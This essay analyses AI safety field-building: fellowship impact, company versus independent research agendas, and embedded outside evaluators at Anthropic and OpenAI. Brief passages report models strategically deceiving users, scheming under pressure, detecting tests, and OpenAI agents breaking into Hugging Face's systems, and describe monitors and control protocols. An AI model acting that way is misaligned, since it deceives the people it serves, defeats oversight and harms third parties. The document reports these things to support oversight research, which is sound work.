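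The shortage of mentors, however, weakens her argument that recruiting one talented friend is worth a whole career. Another hundred keen students add little if nobody can supervise them. Her claim is most convincing for work that increases the number of supervisors, such as training research managers or helping experienced people move into the field, and less so for another introductory course.

Bergal asked several people outside field-building for their views. Shlegeris said he did not know how many of these hires had the ability she described, but that those who did should strongly consider field-building. He thought the kind of reasoning that would have discouraged people from working on MATS in its early days had proved thoroughly wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that field-building was underrated but put more emphasis on researchers doing it alongside their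 research. His version suits the shortage of mentors better, because researchers who leave to run a programme can no longer supervise anyone's experiments, while those who mentor one day a week can also continue their own research.

One commenter thought career risk was keeping people out, and proposed insuring founders against it. If a field-building project failed and its founder couldn't find another decent job, the funder would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected few claims, because people good enough to receive such an offer could usually return to other work.

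A more basic objection is that new recruits will arrive too late. Another commenter, who expects transformative AI in 2028, guessed that half of those who start in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems in research ability. A third replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand and respond to the risks, and that capable newcomers will use AI to learn faster. Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year, so the objection applies mainly to programmes for schoolchildren.

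Kairos has since reported that its most promising participants now take five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mostly to a greater sense of urgency, with some people leaving university or well-paid jobs. But these figures cover only roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% in its programme for university group organisers.

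The employers MATS interviewed gave the objection some support. Experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. If they are right, courses that teach people to run standard experiments will lose much of their value, whether a donor or a company pays for them. The change would favour programmes that develop judgment about which experiments are worth running.

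Other commenters worried that safety programmes also supply people who make AI more capable. Someone replying from MATS's side said that eight of its alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. That is far less favourable than in the 2024 survey, where 56 respondents worked on alignment and one on capabilities, though the eight-to-one ratio comes from tracking careers rather than from a survey. The same person guessed that one additional safety researcher offsets about 100 additional capabilities researchers, because so many people already work on capabilities. If so, eight to one is very good, but the figure of 100 is even harder to establish than p0.

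One critic argued that the movement to reduce AI risk helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which might make field-building harmful overall. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. She thinks a world without either would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She expects future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones may have, because so much money and talent now enter the industry for other reasons.

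### Comparing applicants at the admission line

Thomas-Walters proposes a better way to measure a programme's effect, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. A programme that gives each applicant a score and admits those above a certain line turns away some people who are nearly identical to the last ones it accepts. The effect at the line is

effect = (share in the field just above the line) − (share in the field just below it)

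This estimates p1 − p0 for people near the line. The steps are simple:

1. Choose an outcome before looking at the data, for example full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Take the scores from old applications.
3. Find out from public profiles what applicants on both sides of the line are doing now, without telling the people who check the profiles who was admitted.
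4. Compare the two groups.

Nobody has to fill in a survey, and mentors can still choose their own fellows. However, the programme needs applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data this way.

Applying the test to MATS is harder than it sounds. Applications have grown from 1,184 to 2,210 in four cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. After removing duplicates, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants through selection:

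| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The most obvious cutoff to use is the one for reaching review by mentors, but comparing applicants just above and below it would mostly mean comparing two groups of people whom MATS rejected. Passing this cutoff made almost no difference to a borderline applicant's chance of a place. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who got through in the usual way on the main research track. For most applicants, passing depended on a score from an AI model, which was based 50% on research skills, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills.

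The useful comparison is between the 126 people who received offers and the other 63 ranked by mentors, who were put on the waiting list. Because each mentor or team made its own list, the test should compare people near the cut-off on the same list and then combine the results. This assumes that small differences in rank predict little about how people's careers would have turned out. MATS (2026) provides some support for this assumption, finding that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. But mentors also use interviews and work tests, so their rankings contain more information than the applications do.

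One cohort is too small to give a precise answer. If 80% of the 126 and 60% of the 63 were in the field 18 months later, the estimated effect would be 20 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Using only people close to the line would widen the margin. Combining four cohorts of this size would reduce the 14-point margin to about seven. Thomas-Walters suggests combining data from several programmes.

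Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If some of the people just below the admission cutoff get in a year later, the gap between the groups shrinks and MATS looks less effective than it is. Displacement has the opposite effect, as the French job-search experiment suggested. To measure displacement, Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied.

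Someone who works with the training programme ML4Good raised another problem. Its organisers expect that the best three participants in a class of 15 will often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and those three are never near the admission cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. Both points may be right, in which case the test is more useful for deciding whether to expand a programme by ten places than whether to run it at all.

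Kidd objected to choosing at random among the best applicants for one cohort. Mentors are volunteers who expect to choose their own fellows, and he thinks there is too little time before advanced AI arrives to risk a weaker cohort. These objections don't apply to a study of past decisions.

MATS has application data going back to its sixth cohort, in summer 2024, before Anthropic's fellowship began. The same test could therefore show whether company hiring has reduced MATS's effect. Applicants rejected in 2026 could apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's fellowship instead. If these are good substitutes, the gap between applicants just above and just below the line should be smaller than it was in 2024. The results for summer 2026 will not be available until late 2027. With two cohorts of the 2026 size, the margin of error on the change would be about 20 points, so the test could detect a collapse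 in MATS's effect but not a moderate decline.

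## Whether independent programmes change what researchers work on

Comparing applicants on either side of an admission line would show whether MATS gets people into AI safety. It would miss the fellow who was coming anyway but leaves with a different research question. Such changes of direction are the main argument for funding independent programmes even if companies come to recruit everyone the field needs. The argument has four steps:

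1. Employers choose and reward work that serves their own plans.
2. Early training fixes the questions a researcher asks and their sense of what matters.
3. Independent programmes expose people to several views of the risks, whereas an employer mostly offers its own.
4. Independent programmes therefore change the field's direction even when they add nobody to it.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. For example, if the effects of training fade quickly, someone who spends ten weeks at MATS on an unfashionable question and then joins OpenAI will soon be working on whatever OpenAI needs.

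### Why companies direct research and universities leave it free

Economic theory offers some support for the first step. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask which research belongs in universities and which in companies. In their model, universities commit to letting scientists choose their projects. A company cannot credibly promise this, because once it has hired a scientist it gains by assigning the most profitable work. Scientists value the choice, so a company has to pay them more.

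Suppose a scientist could earn R outside research. After looking at an idea, the scientist will prefer either a practical approach, which might bring the idea closer to a product, or an alternative that will not. Let α be the chance of preferring the practical approach, and z the extra pay it takes to make someone do the work they like less. A university pays R. A company always insists on the practical approach, so it pays R + (1 − α)z. If that approach succeeds with probability p, and success is worth V, the expected gains are:

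Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

University: αpV − R

The company does better when pV is greater than z. At the last stage of a project, V is the value of the finished product. At an earlier stage, V is smaller because success only makes it possible to attempt the next stage. If the stage is early enough, pV falls below z and it is better to leave scientists free. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. If the last nine have a one in a thousand chance of all succeeding, completing the first is worth about $10 million. Saving on salaries then matters more than keeping everyone on task.

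They also work through an example of an eight-stage project, assuming for simplicity that university scientists cost nothing. The best plan leaves the first three stages to universities and gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, because at company wages it hires too few people for the early work.

Another version of the model deals more directly with what researchers choose to work on. In this version, an idea may lead to two projects, an applied one that is two stages from a product and a more basic one that is five stages away. The basic project can be more valuable than the applied one at university wages and still lose money at company wages. When that happens, a company puts everyone on the applied project, while university scientists who follow their own interests will make some progress on both.

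The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biology PhDs received and found that pay was roughly 20–30% lower in jobs that offered some freedom to choose research or encouraged publication. Aghion and colleagues think this understates the value of freedom, since some scientists would not work for a company at any salary and so never appear in such data. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, applied the theory to mouse genetics and predicted that private researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents, while academics pursued longer lines of work.

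The theory fits AI safety imperfectly because V is what a product earns, and a safety method can be worth a great deal to the public but very little to the company that develops it. Companies therefore have a reason to neglect some safety work at every stage, which strengthens the first step of the argument.

The other difference weakens the argument, because most fellows, unlike the university scientists in the model, do not choose their own projects. A MATS fellow usually works on something a mentor has proposed, so the mentor has the control that the model gives to a company's owner. The programmes most like the model's university leave the subject open, such as the MATS Residency or the doctoral fellowships that Open Philanthropy awarded until 2022.

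### What OpenAI and the ARM Fund say

OpenAI accepts part of the case for outside research. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, published in February 2026 when the company announced its grant to the Alignment Project, says frontier companies are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power. But it also says that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It argues that independent teams should test different assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's roadmap.

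OpenAI adds that today's main methods may not scale, in which case research unrelated to them would matter most. This treats outside research as insurance, which might be worth paying for even if company methods work and most of it could look wasted. The division of labour also suits OpenAI, since the company can concentrate on safety methods that it can use in its products. Still, it is a notable concession from a company that competes for the same researchers.

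The ARM Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, goes further in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. It gives four reasons to fund researchers at nonprofits and universities:

- Companies have a financial incentive to play down catastrophic risks and to prefer solutions that help their business.
- Outsiders may find it easier to disagree with a company or to say that it is acting irresponsibly.
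- Companies favour research that suits their strengths and neglect alignment theory, robustness, and interpretability work on small models.
- Companies fund established researchers but do little to train newcomers.

The fund was arguing for its own existence, and parts of its argument are now out of date. Anthropic's fellowship has largely addressed the fourth point. The third point was only partly right about robustness, which made up 13% of company safety papers between 2022 and mid-2024.

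The ARM Fund also complained that the industry's joint AI Safety Fund concentrated on red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. A later round of the AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The round followed calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content. One grant pays Apollo Research to build monitors that can detect when a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, known as scheming, without looking inside the model. The round was somewhat broader than the ARM Fund's description, but none of the four calls was for alignment theory.

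### Which subjects companies neglect

The 13% comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the best-known attempt to find out what companies leave undone. It sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, assigning each to one subject. Four subjects account for 69 of the papers: improving the human feedback that models learn from (31), interpretability (19), robustness (10) and safety evaluations (9).

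Companies do not publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each subject would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They used this to forecast which subjects companies would continue to neglect. Two years later it is possible to check some of the forecasts:

| Subject | Papers out of 80 | Forecast in 2024 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
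| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little growth, though Anthropic might continue | A listed research area in Anthropic's fellowship |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little growth, though DeepMind was already interested | Google DeepMind is helping to fund up to $10 million of outside research |
| Safety by design (systems built to be safe from the start) | 2 | Little growth | LawZero, a nonprofit, works on it with philanthropic money and an Alignment Project grant |
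| Control (keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned) | 0 | Some growth | A listed research area in Anthropic's fellowship |

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading even at the time. DeepMind had already built a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, but the papers about them did not meet the search criteria.

The forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues thought that such research would alarm the public and could expose a company to lawsuits by proving that it knew of a danger. But Anthropic now has its fellows do this research, which suggests that what employees care about can outweigh a company's incentives. A donor who used the 2024 list to choose subjects could have paid for work that Anthropic was about to do anyway.

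AI control supports the argument for independence better. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed the idea. In one protocol, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's code for hidden backdoors. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would work on control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and Anthropic has done so. However, ideas have also spread from Anthropic to outside researchers, as with model organisms research.

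*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used an AI model to sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by subject. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and dated from January 2020 to March 2025. The study found a different gap, with company research increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. *Whose Safety?* later found a similar concentration on a few technical subjects across the field.

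Strauss and colleagues were most worried about the harm AI does once people are using it. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and similar subjects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers on generative AI matched. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. A keyword search will have missed some relevant papers, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

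The small difference between 4% and 6% counts against the argument that freedom changes what people study. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with eight from companies, although they produced only a little over twice as many papers overall. But on hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, so these subjects made up a larger share of the companies' work. Academics can choose these subjects but often cannot get the data, because only the companies have records of conversations and safety incidents. Researchers on an independent fellowship would have the same difficulty getting data.

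Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives and partly on the ideas of writers such as Nick Bostrom about existential risk. They say these ideas spread through the companies' research and eventually reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. If they are right, ideas that philanthropic field-building helped to spread have already changed the direction of research, including research that companies pay for. Strauss and colleagues think the resulting research is too narrow, but someone who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI would see the change as a success. Their own project is supported by the Sloan Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which have their own concerns.

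### What independent programmes offer

Project lists give some idea of the range of subjects in fellowships. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors that four independent programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) had made public by December 2026, and tagged them by theme. Garg describes each project as a bet on how to train the next researchers. Mechanistic interpretability, the first theme in the findings, was also the second most common subject in the company papers of 2022–24, so the independent programmes cover some of the same ground as companies.

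These lists show what mentors offer, but not whether a programme changes what fellows work on. A fellow who picks an interpretability project may already have planned to work on interpretability. It would help to tag the projects in Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships in the same way, and to ask fellows in all six programmes what they had intended to study.

SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed studying regulation in other fields to learn how governments might screen orders for synthetic DNA. In another, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley proposed detecting signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and stopping it before it acts. They took the behaviours to look for from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, the simulated-office project that fellows at the company had worked on. So academic mentors in an independent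 programme were training people on a problem that a company's fellowship had helped to define.

Anthropic's mentors cover a wider range of research than the argument's third step implies. Their areas include scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people struggle to judge), robustness, control, model organisms, interpretability, security and model welfare. Model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, has no obvious commercial use. But none of these areas deals with whether Anthropic should be building more capable models. Someone with doubts about that would probably get more help from a mentor elsewhere.

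### Limits on publishing and criticism

A company influences its researchers' work partly through what it lets them publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, but note that it had also shifted from pure research towards building its Gemini models. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may keep safety research private because it can make a rival's models more useful, show attackers how to get round a safeguard, or take too long to write up.

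Some companies have also restricted criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements with some former staff. What employees may tell outsiders is still disputed, as shown by the conflict over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

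Even so, several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Most of Anthropic's fellows have published their work. Independent researchers may also hold back if they hope to work for a company or rely on one for access to its models.

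### Does early training last?

The second step of the argument has the least evidence. Marius Hobbhahn's career fits it well, since he founded Apollo Research to work on a problem he had identified at MATS. But he was one of a few people Bergal chose to describe, and the usual effect may be much weaker.

Interpretability provides a counterexample. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed its agenda over the previous year. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer models in detail, but now chooses problems that matter directly for safety and that its members are unusually well placed to solve. It changed partly because most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour of large models acting as agents over long tasks. The team found that interpretability researchers' skills, tools and tastes transferred well to neglected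 problems outside the field.

If that is generally true, training gives people methods and judgment but leaves them able to change what they work on. Tastes may still matter, since a researcher trained in interpretability will probably notice different problems from one trained in economics. However, Nanda's team was free to change course, and junior employees often aren't, so their current manager may influence what they work on more than an earlier mentor does.

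Aghion and colleagues' model implies that a change in research direction should last longest in people who go on to choose their own projects. More than half of the fellows in MATS's spring 2024 extension went on to independent research or doctorates, so they probably had some choice of subject. Fellows who take junior jobs at companies will have less. A programme that wanted to influence the field's direction could therefore favour applicants who are likely to found organisations or lead research groups.

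### How independent are independent programmes?

Many MATS mentors work at frontier companies, and Nanda's stream of fellows is well known. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places MATS in the same top tier as the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, singling out Nanda's stream, though it describes the ranking as partly intuitive. A company researcher who mentors at MATS can propose a project the company would not fund. But these mentors know their employer's problems best, and fellows who want to be hired have good reason to work on them.

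Employers also influence programmes from the outside, for example through Anthropic's work test for MATS applicants and the interviews MATS held with hiring managers. Even if every mentor worked at a university, a fellow with ten weeks to produce a result would still tend to choose a question that leads to a paper and a useful reference over a slow theoretical problem that may lead to neither.

Attending several programmes could expose people to more than one view of the risks, but most fellows attend only one. In the data behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. For the rest, any variety of views has to come from within a single programme, and a fellow who spends the whole time with one mentor may not hear many.

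Donors have priorities too. The Future of Life Institute's Buterin fellowships, for example, are only for people who intend to work on existential risks from AI. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team is small, so a few people's priorities can affect many programmes. Some philanthropic money also comes from people who own shares in AI companies. A student who moves from a company fellowship to a donor-funded one may be exchanging one funder's view of the risks for another's.

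Outsiders cannot study some questions because they lack access to companies' training runs and unreleased models. Anthropic budgets more than seven times as much for each fellow's computing as MATS does, but a larger budget would not buy that access. Independent programmes can most influence what researchers work on where companies have little reason to do the work and outsiders can do it without special access. Alignment theory and parts of multi-agent safety meet both conditions. Interpretability research on small models needs no special access, and Delaney and colleagues think it suits universities well. Companies have little reason to study the harms that Strauss and colleagues want studied, but outsiders often need special access to study them.

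### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker, where he eventually led a team that investigated the beliefs behind its work on AI. He says many people in AI wish for that kind of time to work out what they think. Donor funding gave him that time, as the argument for independence recommends, before he joined an AI company.

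In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains the move. He thought the job might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that his background suited it. He had also been writing about AI companies from a distance and wanted to see how his ideas about alignment worked in practice. But he was not sure it was the right decision. He acknowledged that the greatest danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much.

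Several of his worries concern direction:

- **Concentration.** Anthropic already employs so many of the people concerned about safety that the field risks groupthink and dependence on one company. People may also become less willing to criticise it. Carlsmith accepted that he was adding to the problem.
- **Speech.** He agreed to get Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He expected social pressure and lack of time to limit him as well.
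- **Changing views.** He thinks people absorb the opinions around them, so he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. He did not want to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues'.
- **Money.** Shares in Anthropic would give him a reason to avoid anything that hurt its business. He planned to accept them for now, partly because he could donate some of the proceeds, and to keep the decision under review.

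Carlsmith also considered the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race to build advanced AI. His best guess was that it does more good, because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models and sharing evidence of danger. He did not think this question settled whether he should work there, since someone can do good work inside an organisation that is harmful overall.

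Anthropic hired Carlsmith although he wrote that he was more worried about misalignment than he thought most of its staff were. In the same essay, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk. This is evidence against the idea that companies hire only people who share their views. But Carlsmith was well known and could settle the terms of his public writing before he started. A new graduate has less bargaining power and hasn't had seven years, as Carlsmith had, to work out which views to defend.

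One reader of the essay thought that many Anthropic employees shared his views, but that those views did not seem to guide the company's lobbying. If so, a programme can shape what researchers believe without changing what their employer does, and donors should be careful not to mistake one for the other.

### The comparison nobody has published

Researchers could test the argument by checking whether people who trained in independent programmes later work on different questions from similar people who trained at companies. No such comparison appears to have been published. The mappings of papers sort them by institution and do not record where each author trained, while the surveys of alumni mostly cover jobs.

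A study could follow Anthropic's fellows and MATS fellows who started at about the same time. Two years later, people who did not know where each researcher had trained would sort the researchers' papers by subject. They could also record how far each subject overlapped with companies' published research agendas. Simply comparing the two groups would mislead, because people who like theory may avoid Anthropic's fellowship. The applications would help correct for this, since many applicants said what they wanted to work on. The best evidence would come from people who had offers from both programmes, but there may be very few of them.

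Small numbers are a problem even for the simple version. Anthropic has had just over 200 fellows, and about 130 of them have published. Suppose that 20% of those 130 later work on subjects that companies neglect, compared with 30% of an equal number of MATS fellows. The margin of error on the difference would be about ten points, so a real effect of that size could easily look like chance. Including OpenAI's fellows and those from later cohorts would help, but it would mean waiting longer.

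Researchers could also compare people who now work for the same employer. If Anthropic staff who came through MATS propose different projects from those who came through Anthropic's own fellowship, their current employer cannot explain the difference, though differences in who applied to each programme might. If the two groups propose similar projects, either the effects of their training have faded or the two programmes, which share some mentors, taught similar things.

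## Independent organisations that check the companies

An interpretability paper can be just as useful whether its author trained at MATS or at Anthropic, but it matters a great deal who pays the person judging whether Anthropic's models are safe. Many evaluators have learned their skills from company researchers, but an evaluator that a company had founded and funded would be little more credible than the company's own safety team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes it a condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

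### How Apollo Research began

Apollo Research exists because donors supported its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, several times over.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says his personal grant in 2022 eased his worries about money and encouraged him because someone else was willing to bet on him. At MATS the next year, he had time to develop a research agenda and run many experiments, and he found Apollo's first members. His mentor there, Evan Hubinger, supported his plan to start an organisation, and other people in the San Francisco Bay Area told him to try even if it might well fail. Philanthropists then provided the starting capital.

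Apollo dates its founding to 29 May 2023, about five months before the Bletchley Park summit. According to Apollo Research (2024), it prepared a demonstration for the summit in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user. In December 2024 it published tests of six frontier models, several of which could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release versions.

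Donors were probably the only people who would have funded Apollo in early 2023, because no government institute was testing models yet and Apollo had little to sell to investors. Someone else might eventually have built tests for deception, but the donations would still have been valuable for starting that work earlier, when governments and companies were just beginning to decide what to test for.

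MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations. If that holds for all of the more than 630 researchers it has supported, about 60 people have done so, though the number of organisations is lower because founders often work together. The figure covers every kind of organisation and does not show how many survived. The first cohort of MATS's founding track ended only on 4 December, so it is too early for results.

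The earlier formula counts a founder as one entrant, which can be far too low. Suppose that ten of every 100 fellows pair up to found five organisations, and that only one of the five lasts and would not have existed without the fellowship. If it grows to 19 staff, the number McAleese counted at Apollo in 2025, it will have created almost as many posts as there were additional entrants (21) in the example after companies began recruiting. Some of those posts would go to people who already had safety jobs, but their old posts would then be open to others.

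### Evaluators inside Anthropic

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing at that stage is not enough. A model can do harm before release, while the company is using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, which a test of the model does not cover. And models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

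In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. It needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. An outside body can compare rival companies this way, whereas no company would let a competitor's safety team examine its unreleased models.

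In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic began on 15 October with six people from METR, who received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

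Three weeks later METR published two reports on Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment.

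In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host in public, although the disagreement was fairly mild.

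Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. An accountant's signature on a financial audit is useful because accountants apply agreed rules. If Cotra is right, readers of AI safety evaluations need the evidence itself, and redactions are a bigger problem for them than they would be in a financial audit.

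### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named its own outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements vary, as the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the assessors' own announcements make clear:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
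| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

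Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has explained its terms most fully. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether they can see anything beyond what the agreement covers, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about that model. This restriction is serious because harm from internal use is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

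There are some safeguards. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows the company to ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip but gives it some control over what may be the most revealing evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

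Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence on decisions. By 4 December, Apollo was in dispute with OpenAI about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

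The pilot seems to fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the start-up for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a supplier whose findings go mainly to its client is only a limited check on it.

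### Redwood and the OpenAI incident

Outside investigators are also needed at short notice. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

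OpenAI could easily have afforded an investigation, but it could not have created an experienced, independent team in the weeks after the incident. Redwood's earlier work on AI control helped prepare it to investigate agents that had gone wrong. A donor who funds such a group is partly paying for it to be available when an incident occurs, much as a city pays for its fire brigade between fires. Counts of papers or alumni do not measure this benefit.

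### Could someone else have paid?

Governments already do some of this testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said the American and British government institutes had tested its models, as had METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. Some outside testing would therefore have continued even if every donor-funded evaluator had closed.

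Governments also help pay for independent evaluators. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. A government could easily afford the sums METR needs. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The total of $15 million is about a sixth of the UK institute's annual budget.

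Relying on governments alone to check AI companies would be risky. The American centre had stopped publishing its findings by August 2026, and a minister who wanted good relations with a company could keep an unwelcome result private. Independent evaluators with several funders can keep publishing if one funder loses interest.

AI companies could pay evaluators fees instead, but an evaluator that depended on fees would have a strong reason to keep its client happy. Accounting firms also take money from the companies they audit, but the law requires large companies to have audits and restricts conflicts of interest. A company that dislikes its auditor's opinion cannot simply go without an audit. OpenAI's assessors have less protection, because OpenAI can decline to repeat a pilot it dislikes.

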